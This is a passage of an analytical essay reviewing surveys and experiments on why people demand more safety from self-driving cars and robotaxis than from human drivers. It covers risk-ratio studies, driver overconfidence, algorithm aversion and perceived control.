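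A more serious difficulty is that the ratio depends on how sensitive people are to changes in risk, as well as on what they think of self-driving cars. At one death per 100,000, the South Korean lines show 50% accepting human-driven cars and about 35% accepting self-driving ones. Making the self-driving cars ten times safer would raise acceptance by only 22 percentage points, so they would have to be between four and five times safer to close the gap of about 15 points. If respondents had been twice as sensitive, the same gap would have produced a ratio of only about 2.

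People are also bad at judging tiny probabilities, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents may not feel much difference between one death per 100,000 and one per million. If that flattened the lines, it also inflated the ratio, so the exact multiple is uncertain. The finding that people accept less risk from self-driving cars is fairly secure, since it appeared in both countries and at all three levels of severity.

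### They reject ordinary driving too

Liu and colleagues use a figure of 8.5 road deaths per 100,000 people a year for South Korea, which is more than eight times the level that half the respondents would accept from human-driven cars. On the fitted line, only about 24% of them accept their country's present risk. The equivalent figure for China is about 14%. Yet in each country, more than 70% of the people who answered the questionnaire about human-driven cars had a driving licence.

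These people were not necessarily confused, since someone can drive to work every morning and still think the number of road deaths is a disgrace. If they took "accept" to mean "be content with", they were describing how safe they would like the roads to be, not how safe a car must be before they would ride in it. The questions encouraged that reading because they gave deaths across a whole population and did not mention any particular trip.

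The comparison between the two kinds of car still holds despite this problem, because both groups answered the same question. The absolute thresholds are less reliable. For half the respondents to accept self-driving cars, the cars would have to be 38 times safer than South Korea's present roads and 376 times safer than China's. These figures are poor forecasts of ridership, because the same reasoning would predict that hardly anybody in either country drives.

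Liu and colleagues nevertheless turn the figures into a scale for regulators. A self-driving car no safer than a human driver would be unacceptable, one four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and one dozens or hundreds of times safer than present traffic would be broadly acceptable. They don't propose using the scale immediately, partly because delay would lead to more deaths, which Kalra and Groves at RAND have estimated.

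Waymo's record is good on this scale, though not on every measure. Its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as the human benchmark for injury crashes and nearly 20 times as safe for serious injuries, but only about three times as safe by the broader IIHS count. The main threshold is for deaths, though, and Waymo's record is still too short to judge its cars on that.

### A taxi with no driver

The other three studies asked about a single ride, which is closer to a passenger's decision. In Study 2, 292 students at a Chinese university imagined taking a taxi. Half of them read that the taxi driver had "the average safety performance of all human drivers", and the other half read the same thing about a self-driving car. All the students rated from 1 to 10 their fear, dread and trust, and how acceptable the risks of the trip were. Liu and colleagues averaged the fear and dread ratings into one score,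 which I call dread here.

Study 3 repeated the experiment with 273 South Korean students and added a question about willingness to ride. In Study 4, another 120 South Koreans read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver.

| Average rating, 1 to 10 | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
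| Trust | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

At the same stated level of safety, the students who were asked about willingness were clearly less willing to take the self-driving taxi than the one with a human driver. The Chinese students were not asked this, but they reported more dread of the self-driving taxi (6.31 against 3.96) and less trust in it (5.37 against 6.38). This looks like algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs equally well. It counts against the idea that people choose between similar rides on risk alone, unless the students didn't believe that the risks were equal. The descriptions also differed in more than the driver, since only the self-driving group read that the car had no steering wheel or pedals.

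Liu and colleagues estimated that dread accounted for 1.19 points of the roughly 1.5-point difference in willingness, and trust for 0.39. But in both countries, only trust made a detectable difference to whether the students judged the risk acceptable. A student could apparently find the risk tolerable and still not want to get in the car. The analysis can't establish what caused what, because the students answered all these questions within minutes of each other, and those who disliked the idea of self-driving cars may have reported more dread as a result.

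The taxi that was five times as safe matters most for the argument that a lower average accident rate is enough. Willingness to ride in it no longer differed significantly from willingness to ride with a human driver, and trust and acceptability were almost the same for both. Dread was still much higher, at 5.36 against 3.51 for the human driver. (The human driver's score rises slightly from 3.45 because Liu and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, sex and driving licences between the groups.) Compared with the equally safe taxi, the safer one narrowed the gap with the human driver by about two-thirds for willingness but by less than two-fifths for dread.

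So a much better safety record might persuade people to ride without making them comfortable. That would fit Pew's finding that fewer than half of past riders would be very comfortable in a driverless car. Self-driving cars would then be somewhat like airliners, which many people board even though they dread them more than cars.

The evidence that willingness recovered is much weaker than the evidence that dread remained. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two groups were equally willing, especially with 120 people in one and 137 in the other. The remaining gap in willingness was 0.46 points, and the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.3. If the true gap were at the upper end, making the car five times as safe would have done very little to restore willingness.

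Study 4 also had no human-driven group of its own. Liu and colleagues reused the one from Study 3, so participants were not randomly assigned to the human-driven or self-driving taxi. The new participants were about three years younger on average, and 31% had a driving licence, compared with 52% in Study 3. No one read about a taxi that was two or three times as safe, so the study is consistent with "four to five times" but can't rule out that willingness would have recovered just as well at a lower multiple.

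Liu and colleagues point out that students may also trust new technology more than older people do. None of the students had experience with a real self-driving taxi. Liu and colleagues call for replications in other countries. Robotaxis are in service in the United States, but the questions in the recent American polls are too different to test the ratio.

### A car that is "100 percent safe"

Some people say they wouldn't ride in a self-driving car even if it were completely safe. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report (EVIR), a market-research project that City & State (2026) traces to the firm Slingshot Strategies, surveyed 2,081 American consumers in March 2026. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Most people still don’t want anything to do with robotaxis* that 53% at first said they would never ride in a robotaxi, and another 26% weren't currently considering it. When the pollsters told them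 to assume that the technology was "100 percent safe", 42% still said never and 22% weren't considering it.

When people were offered a choice between a "100 percent safe" robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver, 12% chose the robotaxi and 56% chose the human driver. A $5 discount on the robotaxi raised the proportion choosing it to 19%.

If the 42% meant what they said, even a crash rate of zero wouldn't persuade them, so it doesn't follow that robotaxis will have to be "near-perfect", as CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* (2026) concludes. But there are good reasons to doubt that all of the 42% were answering the question as the pollsters intended.

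Many respondents probably didn't accept the premise that the car was "100 percent safe". Auto Service World's *Consumers cool on autonomous vehicles* reports another EVIR poll, in which more than half of respondents called robotaxis dangerous and only 5% called them safe. The market-research firm J.D. Power found that nearly 60% of people, riders and non-riders alike, don't think a robotaxi drives any better than a human. People can't easily set that opinion aside because a pollster asks them to. No real car is 100 percent safe either, since other drivers can still hit it. Respondents may reasonably take the phrase for a sales pitch and answer about robotaxis as they imagine them.

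Others may have said "never" because they don't take taxis, whoever is driving. A third or more of the respondents said they don't use taxis, ride-hailing or robotaxis and have no plans to. Hawkins doesn't report how many of them were among the 42%. If they made up exactly a third of the sample and were all among the 42%, the remaining refusers would be only 9% of the sample, or about one in seven potential passengers. If none of them were, well over half of potential passengers would be refusing a perfectly safe ride. That range is too wide to tell from the poll how many potential passengers would refuse to ride however safe the car was.

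Some respondents surely did accept the premise of perfect safety and still preferred a human driver. They may like the conversation, want help with their bags, or worry about drivers' jobs. On a short trip, a flawless robotaxi could remove only the roughly one-in-a-million risk of a serious-injury crash with a human driver, so a fairly mild preference for a human driver might outweigh that benefit.

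Assuring people that the car was safe raised the share who neither ruled out a ride nor said they weren't considering one, from 21% to 36%. That is still a minority, but another 15% of American adults would be valuable to a company. The change probably understates what real evidence could do if people who had just said "never" wanted to be consistent, or overstates it if agreeing with a hypothetical is easier than getting into a car.

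Attitudes to robotaxis vary with where people live. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a January 2026 EVIR survey in which 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Parents in those areas were also more willing to let their children ride (30%, compared with 12% elsewhere). Waymo may have picked cities where people already liked new technology, so the survey can't prove that familiarity changed anyone's mind. Evan Roth Smith, EVIR's head of research, told City & State that people have an "intrinsic, human skepticism", but wholly intrinsic scepticism would be unlikely to differ so much between places.

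## Comparing the car with one's own driving

A self-driving car that is 10% safer than the average driver has nine crashes for every ten that driver has. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of Shariff's co-authors, considers how a rational buyer would judge such a car (Bonnefon, *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*). An average driver would be slightly safer in it, but a much better driver would be less safe.

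Suppose a person avoids a share s of the average driver's crashes, and the car avoids a share c. Letting the car drive multiplies that person's risk by (1 − c)/(1 − s), so the risk falls only if c is greater than s. The car in Bonnefon's example avoids 10% of crashes, so for someone who has half as many crashes as average, it would multiply the risk by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

People have to guess their own s. Someone who guesses high can accept the crash statistics, care about risk and respond to evidence, and still decline to ride in the car. They would be denying only step 2 of the argument from the average, the claim that *this* passenger runs less risk in the self-driving car.

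### How good drivers think they are

Most people rate themselves as better-than-average drivers. In the classic demonstration of this better-than-average effect, *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, Svenson (1981) asked 161 people in the United States and Sweden to rank either their safety or their skill as drivers against the other participants. Among the Americans, 88% put themselves above the median for safety and 93% for skill, compared with 77% and 69% of the Swedes.

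Each of those percentages comes from only about 40 people, but a larger study has replicated the finding. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. On the scale closest to Svenson's, 93% rated themselves safer than the median driver and 91% more skilled. That scale had no option for "exactly average". When Koppel and colleagues added one, the skill figure fell to 78%, but the safety figure fell only to 91%.

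In *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?*, Elvik (2013) argues that much of the ridicule of drivers who call themselves safer than average is misplaced. Most drivers can be safer than the mean because a few reckless drivers can raise the mean accident rate. In the data sets Elvik examined, about 70% to 90% of drivers were safer than the mean. The human benchmark for robotaxis is also a mean, so most people who say they are safer than that benchmark are probably right.

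Elvik's point doesn't apply to Svenson's drivers, because they compared themselves with the median, and at most half of a group can be above its median.

Individual drivers also don't seem to know how they compare with others. In *Self-preserving assessments of skill?* (1996), a driving instructor assessed more than 100 people who had earlier rated themselves. Their self-ratings were unrelated to the instructor's assessments. An instructor can judge skill better than habits such as texting or driving tired, so this isn't quite a test of safety. Still, a driver who feels sure of being in the top tenth may have little evidence for it.

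People disagree about what good driving is. In the four experiments of *I am a better driver than you think* (2013), participants expected others to rate their driving lower than they rated it themselves, apparently because they were using their own definitions of driving ability. One driver may pride himself on quick reflexes, and another on driving carefully enough not to need them. Both may be excellent by their own standards, but only their crash rates matter when comparing them with a robotaxi.

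### What they ask of the car

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three studies that measured how people rated their own driving and how safe they would require a self-driving car to be. They preregistered the studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

Study 1 used a representative sample of 1,745 Americans. Half imagined that Uber and Lyft had begun to offer self-driving cars, and the other half that the companies had begun to calculate how safe each human driver was. All participants moved a slider from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents) to show the minimum safety they would need before accepting a ride. On a similar slider, they estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

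The median answer to that last question was 66%. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. According to Bonnefon, the few who considered themselves about 10% safer than average were satisfied with a car 10% safer than average. Those who estimated between 70% and 95% wanted the car to eliminate around 90% of accidents. This is roughly how Bonnefon's rational buyers would behave if they believed their own estimates.

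Shariff and colleagues conclude that the respondents "vastly overestimated" their own safety, but Study 1 alone can't establish that. Half of all drivers could have 34% of the mean crash rate if the other half averaged 166% of it, though that would be a remarkable split. The slider also stopped at zero, so respondents couldn't rate themselves worse than average. Few seem to have wanted to, since only 7% put themselves below 10%. More seriously, many respondents may have read "66%" as "safer than 66% of drivers", as Shariff and colleagues themselves suspect.

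In Study 2, another 896 Americans therefore rated their own driving safety as a percentile. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. If the sample was representative, the respondents can't all be right, because half of them put themselves in the top quarter of drivers.

The question about the car was less clear than the one about the driver. Respondents read an explanation of "10% safer" and "50% safer" based on a person's lifetime chance of dying in a crash, but had to answer with the percentage of drivers the car would have to be safer than. These standards are very different. In the invented town, a car with 10% fewer crashes than the average would still be more dangerous than 90% of the drivers. The question also started with buying a car, while the answer scale was about riding in one. Study 2 is good evidence of what people think of their own driving,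 but its thresholds for the car are therefore hard to interpret.

People who rated their own driving highly demanded more of the car in both studies, but the link was much weaker in Study 2. In Study 1, people who thought they drove better than the 50% mark had about a quarter of other people's odds of accepting a self-driving car at that mark. In Study 2, they had a little over half of other people's odds of accepting the car, but only about a seventh for a human driver at the same mark. So when people answered in percentiles, their opinion of their own driving predicted their demands of a human driver much better than their demands of a self-driving car.

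Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found a similar pattern in an online sample of American drivers. Most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one or would buy one. Most also wanted this before they would allow the cars on public roads, but comparing the car with one's own driving makes little sense for that decision. If a self-driving car takes over from a drunk driver, other road users are safer whenever it drives better than he would have, even if it drives worse than they do. Some of these drivers may have been using their own driving as a general standard of decent driving, rather than working out whether they personally would be safer.

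### Telling people about the bias

If people demand so much of the car because they overrate their own driving, lowering their self-ratings should make them demand less. Study 3 tested this on 1,925 online workers in May 2018.

Shariff and colleagues told a random half of the participants about the better-than-average effect, with a definition and three examples: physical attractiveness, teaching ability and safe driving. The other half read nothing about it. Everyone then rated their own driving as a percentile. On the next page, they gave the percentile they would require of the driver in a ride-sharing car. A random half of each group answered about a human driver, and the rest answered about a self-driving car.

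Overall, people required a human driver to be at the 68th percentile and a self-driving car to be at the 79th. Shariff and colleagues report the effect of the lesson on these requirements mainly through test statistics, but it is possible to work back from those to approximate averages:

| Average percentile | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Own driving | 73 | 61 |
| Required of a human driver | about 72 | about 64 |
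| Required of a self-driving car | about 80 | about 78 |

The lesson lowered people's opinion of their own driving, though they still placed themselves well above the middle. It also lowered what they required of a human driver by about 8 points. The drop of about 2 points for the self-driving car was not statistically significant. By the same calculation, the true effect for the car could be anywhere from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 5, so the lesson may have lowered that requirement a little. But the effect was clearly smaller for the car than for the human driver.

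Studies 1 and 2 could show only a correlation. People who rate their own driving highly require more safety from self-driving cars, but that doesn't mean the rating causes the requirement. Careful people might both drive carefully and be strict about the cars they get into, and teaching them about overconfidence wouldn't make them less careful. The link might also come partly from how people use sliders, since someone who drags one slider to the far right may well do the same with the next. Study 3 changed people's self-ratings directly, and the level of safety they required barely moved. Shariff and colleagues accept that self-ratings "may not have a tight causal impact" on that level.

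The experiment doesn't rule out a causal link. Participants who had just read that people overrate their driving could easily have guessed that they should give a lower number, and may have done so without believing it. The lesson might also have changed what percentiles meant to them. After learning that most people who claim to be in the top quarter aren't, they might have been more impressed by a human driver at the 64th percentile, but not by a machine at the same level. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to attract robotaxi passengers by telling people that they drive worse than they think.

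The thresholds themselves may be unreliable. A passenger who insisted on a driver at or above the 68th percentile would have to turn down about two in three taxi drivers, if taxi drivers are like drivers in general. Yet people routinely take taxis without asking how safe the driver is. They may assume that professionals are better than average, but it seems more likely that they state a standard they don't enforce. They might not enforce their standard for self-driving cars either. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hypothetical and that behaviour could differ substantially.

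### Why the machine faces a higher bar

Something other than self-regard must explain most of the 11-point gap between the human driver and the self-driving car in Study 3. Shariff and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, a term from work on forecasting.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to use information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate they had been. Some watched a statistical model make forecasts, some did both, and some did neither. All of them then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

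The model's forecasts missed by 22 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own, and choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.0 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's. Making forecasts and learning of their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

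Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in three more experiments. In two of them, the model made about half as much error as the participants. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model perform better, and they too mostly became less willing to bet on it.

This fits self-driving cars less well than the shared label suggests. Before participants had seen any forecasts, they had more confidence in the model than in themselves. Their aversion came from watching it make mistakes. Few people surveyed by Shariff and colleagues can have seen a self-driving car in action, though many had probably heard about crashes. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) even argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and they describe the earlier evidence as mixed. So people have no general dislike of algorithms that would explain why they hold the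 car to a higher standard. The gap in Study 3 is real, but calling it "algorithm aversion" does little to explain it.

Another result from the forecasting experiments may be more relevant to driving. When Dietvorst and colleagues made the bonus easier to win, by paying for any forecast within 20 percentile points instead of 5, people became more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and fewer chose the model. Almost everyone who drives succeeds almost every time. A commuter who has driven to work 5,000 times without a serious crash has good reason to feel skilled, although an average driver would very probably have the same record.

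### When a stranger would be driving

The alternative to a robotaxi is usually a ride with another driver, such as an Uber, rather than driving oneself. A passenger's own driving skill doesn't make that ride any safer, so the relevant comparison is between the robotaxi and the hired driver.

People may be more willing to choose a machine over a stranger than over themselves. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had participants bet on either a model's forecasts or another person's. These participants chose the model more often than those in the original experiment, who chose between the model and themselves. The researchers are cautious about comparing separate experiments, but they suggest that aversion to an algorithm may be stronger among the people it would replace.

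Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others*, found that people wanted less automation for themselves than for others, both in a representative sample of 580 Americans and in a smaller one. In a further experiment with 803 people, they traced the difference to participants' flattering views of their own driving. Participants did not think the car would drive any worse for them than for anyone else.

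This result seems to conflict with Study 3, where lowering people's opinion of their own driving barely made the self-driving car more acceptable to them. But Agarwal and colleagues asked people how much of the driving a car should take over, which assumes they would otherwise be driving, while Study 3 asked about a ride-sharing trip with someone or something else driving. Both results make sense if pride in one's own driving discourages people from owning a self-driving car more than from hailing one, though no experiment has yet tested that directly.

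Some people do compare the cars with strangers' driving. In the public comments quoted in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), one person calls the cars "Much safer than Uber drivers." A San Francisco resident describes watching two human drivers run stop signs and nearly hit children. But people who comment are not typical, and those who think poorly of human drivers don't necessarily think well of self-driving cars.

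In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, Rafe and Das (2026) used a 2024 national Pew survey to examine whether concern about other drivers makes people favour AI driving. In the survey, 49% of Americans said people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier. Those who worried more about speeding, drink-driving and phone use around them rated AI's driving slightly higher relative to people's, other things being equal. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their rating by almost as much. A single survey can't establish causation, but this one doesn't support the idea that bad human drivers will push people into robotaxis.

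People's beliefs about the machine seem to matter more. Digital Trends describes a survey of 404 people in which the belief that a machine could drive better than a human was twice as strongly related to acceptance of self-driving cars as any other factor.

Some passengers leave their own car at home to take a robotaxi, and for them the right comparison is with their own driving. Suppose such a person is as good as the median respondent in Study 1 claimed to be, with 66% fewer crashes than average. By the broad IIHS count, Waymo has 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, so she would gain almost nothing by switching. She would gain more on serious injuries. If her advantage held for those crashes too, her risk on a five-mile trip would be about 1 in 2.8 million driving herself, compared with 1 in 18 million in a Waymo. She would have to be 95% safer than the average driver to match the Waymo.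 Her skill would still reduce the benefit of switching to about a third of the one in a million per trip that an average driver gains. A high opinion of one's own driving is therefore a good reason to refuse a car that is 10% safer than average, but a poor reason to think a Waymo is more likely to put you in hospital.

People who can't drive have no driving record to compare with the car's, so Koppel and colleagues sensibly excluded 84 people without a licence from their study. But non-drivers may be uneasy about the cars too. Many of the students in the South Korean taxi experiments had no licence, yet dread of the self-driving taxi was high. Liu and colleagues didn't report the non-drivers' answers separately, but overconfidence in one's own driving can hardly explain unease in someone who has never driven.

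Someone who is blind or has given up their licence might otherwise take a taxi or a bus, get a lift from a relative, or stay at home. For a person who would have stayed at home, a robotaxi adds a little risk however good its safety record, and the reason to take it is to be able to go out.

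## Perceived control

Unlike overconfidence, lack of control could explain why people who have never driven are uneasy about self-driving cars, because passengers in a robotaxi can't steer whether or not they know how to drive. The Bold Italic's *Why We're Not Ready to Relinquish Control to Self-Driving Cars* quotes the psychologist Martin Antony, who names control and predictability as two things that make people comfortable. According to the article, many people already fear the lack of control that comes with being a passenger.

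### Control, choice and skill

Perceived control is a person's belief that they could change what happens, whether or not they could. Actual control is the ability to change it. Doğan, in a thesis on risk-taking by drivers, complains that almost every researcher has defined and named control differently, which makes it hard to combine their findings. In arguments about robotaxis, people also tend to confuse control with having chosen the ride and with confidence in one's own skill. Any of the four can be present without the other three:

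- **Perceived control.** An employer sends a woman who has never driven to a meeting in a driverless shuttle. She believes that a button beside her seat slows it down, but nobody has connected the button.
- **Actual control.** A nurse puts a patient who can't drive into a robotaxi home. He could end the ride early with the "Pull over" button, but he doesn't know it exists.
- **Choice.** A hiker takes a cable car down the mountain instead of the footpath. She knows that she can't stop it, and she has no idea how to operate one.
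- **Confidence in skill.** An ambulance takes a retired bus driver to hospital. He is sure he would drive better, but he didn't choose the trip and can't influence it.

Starr's finding that people tolerate more risk from activities they choose is weak evidence about the effect of control. A skier both chooses the slope and steers down it, so the death rate among skiers can't show whether choice or control makes the risk tolerable.

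### What a feeling of control does

The best-known experiments on perceived control used lotteries, where nobody has any actual control. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds warrant. In one of Langer's experiments, described in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021), 53 office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Twenty-seven chose their ticket and 26 took the one they were given. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96.

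In the other study, participants did not choose their lottery numbers. Some learned their three numbers one at a time over several days, and others learned all three at once. Langer then let them swap their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. So people may turn down a better chance because they feel involved in a worse one. A driver could refuse a safer self-driving car for the same reason, because they feel involved in their own driving.

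Later research has challenged the part of Langer's theory that concerns choice. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that the office workers may have asked for more money because they liked the player on their ticket, or because they would have regretted selling a winner. In 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people, Klusowski and colleagues found hardly any sign that choosing makes people feel luckier. In one lottery, participants either picked three numbers from 1 to 6 or received them at random, and the two groups rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 and 5.45 on a nine-point scale. In another lottery, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50.

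When a prize was hidden in one of several boxes, a minority of the people who chose a box rated it as more likely to hold the prize, but they had already favoured that box before choosing. If this holds outside lotteries, people won't feel in control of a robotaxi merely because they decided to order it. The result is weaker evidence about driving, because drivers constantly act as well as choose, and their actions affect the outcome.

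A feeling of control can also come from good results. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* describes a task in which people press one of two buttons to make a happy face appear. Whichever button they press, they report having some control if the face appears 75% of the time, but little or none if it appears 25% of the time. Almost every car journey ends safely, so some of drivers' sense of control may come from luck and other people's caution.

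The experiments on perceived control that come closest to a passenger's situation are about stress. Around 1970, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed people to bursts of noise at about 108 decibels. They told some participants that a button would stop the noise, but asked them to use it only if they had to. Those participants didn't press the button, yet afterwards they persisted longer at insoluble puzzles and made fewer proofreading errors than people who had heard the same noise without a button.

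A button can reassure people even if it doesn't work. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Researchers gave some of them a dial that supposedly reduced the gas. The dial did nothing, but those patients reported less anxiety and fewer panic symptoms.

Both results suggest that a stop button might make riding in a robotaxi less stressful, even for passengers who never press it, but they don't show that more people would choose to ride. Participants were certain to experience the unpleasant noise or gas, whereas a robotaxi passenger mostly faces a small chance of something bad. Participants also weren't deciding whether to take part in exchange for a ride.

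### In the driver's seat and beside it

Most drivers expect to have fewer accidents than average. Possible reasons include optimism about everything and optimism only about what they think they control. In 1993 the psychologist Frank McKenna tested these explanations by comparing people's expectations as drivers and as passengers, since general optimism should apply in both roles. People thought themselves less likely than average to have an accident when they were driving, but not when someone else was. DeJoy's *Optimum bias and traffic accident risk perception* (1989) reported a consistent result, that people were more optimistic about avoiding the types of accident that seemed more controllable.

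Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed 96 drivers film taken from a moving car. Half imagined that they were driving and half that they were passengers. Nobody had any actual control, so the groups differed only in what they imagined. On average, those who imagined driving chose a speed 9.97 km/h faster than the film, and those who imagined being passengers chose one 6.32 km/h faster.

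The difference of 3.65 km/h suggests that people accept somewhat more risk when they feel in control. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they would follow another car, what gaps in traffic they would accept or when they would overtake. Speed may also be more fun for the person driving, so the people who imagined driving could have chosen a higher speed without thinking it any safer.

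A study on real roads found a similar but uncertain difference. In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, Starkey and Charlton (2020) had 13 volunteers drive a 180-kilometre route in New Zealand and 10 ride it as passengers while a research assistant drove. Another 14 watched video clips in a laboratory. All rated how unsafe they felt at the same 13 places, on a scale from 1 to 10.

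The drivers felt safest and the video watchers least safe, and the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. The difference between drivers and passengers, which matters more here, narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.075). With groups this small, other differences between them could easily have produced that result. For example, the drivers were on average seven years older than the passengers and had held a licence for eight years longer. They could also slow down whenever they felt unsafe, so their ratings may reflect actual control as much as a feeling of it.

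Together, these studies make it plausible that the same road seems more dangerous from the passenger seat. That would help explain why a driver might be reluctant to let the car take over, but not why someone would choose a taxi driver over a robotaxi, since that person is a passenger either way.

### Taxis, airliners, lifts and metros

YouGov asked 1,002 American adults to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver, at the same price and convenience, and 78% chose the human driver. In YouGov's British version of the survey, 85% of 1,000 adults did. Passengers don't steer either kind of taxi, so if loss of control explains these answers, it must be loss of some control other than steering.

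Airline passengers have even less control, and most never see the pilot. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated flying low on control and high on dread, yet found its risk acceptable. Lack of control may therefore contribute to dread without stopping people from accepting a risk. If so, it better explains why people feel uneasy during a ride than why they refuse to take one.

Automatic lifts replaced those with human operators over the twentieth century, and most people now step into one without wondering who is in charge. The comparison with self-driving cars is imperfect, though, because automatic lifts gave passengers some controls. Passengers took over the operator's job of choosing the floor, and they got an alarm button and often a telephone. Some of the buttons do nothing, as on a campus where the "door close" buttons have been disabled, but Clark and Wohl expect most people in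 a hurry to press them repeatedly anyway. Lifts show that passengers can do without an operator, but not that they would be equally calm in a lift with no buttons.

Driverless trains are a closer match. R2DATO (2026), a European project on rail automation, notes that they already run in airports and on city metros such as Copenhagen's, and that the highest grade of automation requires no staff on board. Passengers can't steer or brake a self-driving train or a self-driving car. Yet YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* (2026) found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, while most are uncomfortable about self-driving cars.

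Someone who thinks control is the problem can reply that passengers have more than one kind of it. A taxi passenger can ask the driver to slow down. She can see in the mirror whether he is watching the road or looking at his phone. He will also be hurt if they crash, so he has a strong reason to be careful. This is a good reply as far as taxis are concerned, but it does less well against the rest of the list:

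| A ride the passenger can't steer | Can speak to the driver | Can see whether the driver is alert | Driver shares the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airliner | No | No | Yes |
| Automatic lift | No | No | No |
| Driverless metro with no staff aboard | No | No | No |
| Robotaxi | No | No | No |

A robotaxi is the same as a driverless metro in these three respects. If they were what passengers needed, Londoners should be about as uneasy on a driverless train as in a robotaxi. They may be less uneasy on the train because it runs on its own track, away from cyclists and drunk drivers. Familiarity could also matter, because London's Docklands Light Railway has carried passengers without a driver for decades.

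A June 2026 survey of 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority supports the first explanation. Their most common worry about robotaxis was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48%), followed by road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). These are mainly doubts about the car's competence. People with such doubts may want control as a remedy, but they might stop wanting it if they came to trust the car.

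Some evidence supports the reply. YouGov found that Londoners would be more comfortable on self-driving trains with staff aboard. An attendant shares the passengers' danger and can talk to them, but can also deal with a fight or lead people out of a tunnel. The survey doesn't show which of these would make Londoners more comfortable.

Starkey and Charlton's study is a weak test of whether being able to talk to the driver makes passengers feel safer. The researchers classed their passengers as having "partial control" because passengers can speak to the driver and influence the driving. Those passengers did not feel significantly safer than the people watching clips in a laboratory, but the researchers had asked them to keep conversation to a minimum, so they had little chance to use that influence. A better test would compare passengers who could ask for a lower speed with passengers who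 had to stay silent.

People may also prefer a human driver for reasons unrelated to control. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that British people's biggest fear about driverless cars is job losses. Someone who picks a human-driven taxi to protect the driver's job could still feel relaxed in a driverless one.

A few people find it easier to give up control to a machine than to another driver. Peter Vinsel, an engineer and former semi-professional racing driver interviewed by The Bold Italic, tends to feel tense in the passenger seat but relaxed during test drives in self-driving cars on a track. Yet the most advanced technology he would accept in his own car was antilock brakes. His experience is weak evidence on its own, but it matches Agarwal and colleagues' finding that people want less automation for themselves than for others. Loss of control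 seems to matter most to people who would otherwise be driving, and they are not a robotaxi company's usual customers.

### Giving passengers some control

Even if loss of control explains only part of people's reluctance, giving passengers some control back might help. A company could restore different kinds of control by offering a button that ends the ride, a choice of driving styles, a remote human to talk to, or a working steering wheel.

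The stop button has the best support from the older experiments, because Glass and Singer's participants benefited from having one without pressing it. Waymo's "Pull over" button is similar, but it doesn't work immediately. The delay may not bother a passenger who is merely uncomfortable, but the button gives no added control to one who thinks the car is about to hit something.

A remote agent replaces only part of the conversation a passenger could have with a driver. The agent can explain why the car has stopped, but doesn't share the passenger's danger and may be slow to answer when many cars need help at once, as San Francisco's dispatchers found during the power cut. A help button that leads to a queue could make a passenger feel less in control than having no button, because she was counting on help and has to wait for it.

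A company could test whether such features change who rides by randomly offering customers the same trip with or without them. It would need to measure comfort and willingness separately. When Liu and colleagues described a safer taxi to their students, willingness to ride recovered more than dread did, but a stop button might well reduce dread more than it increases willingness. The company would also have to tell customers about the feature before they decide whether to ride, since those who decline would otherwise never learn of it. However, mentioning it might put some people off by making them wonder why they would need it.

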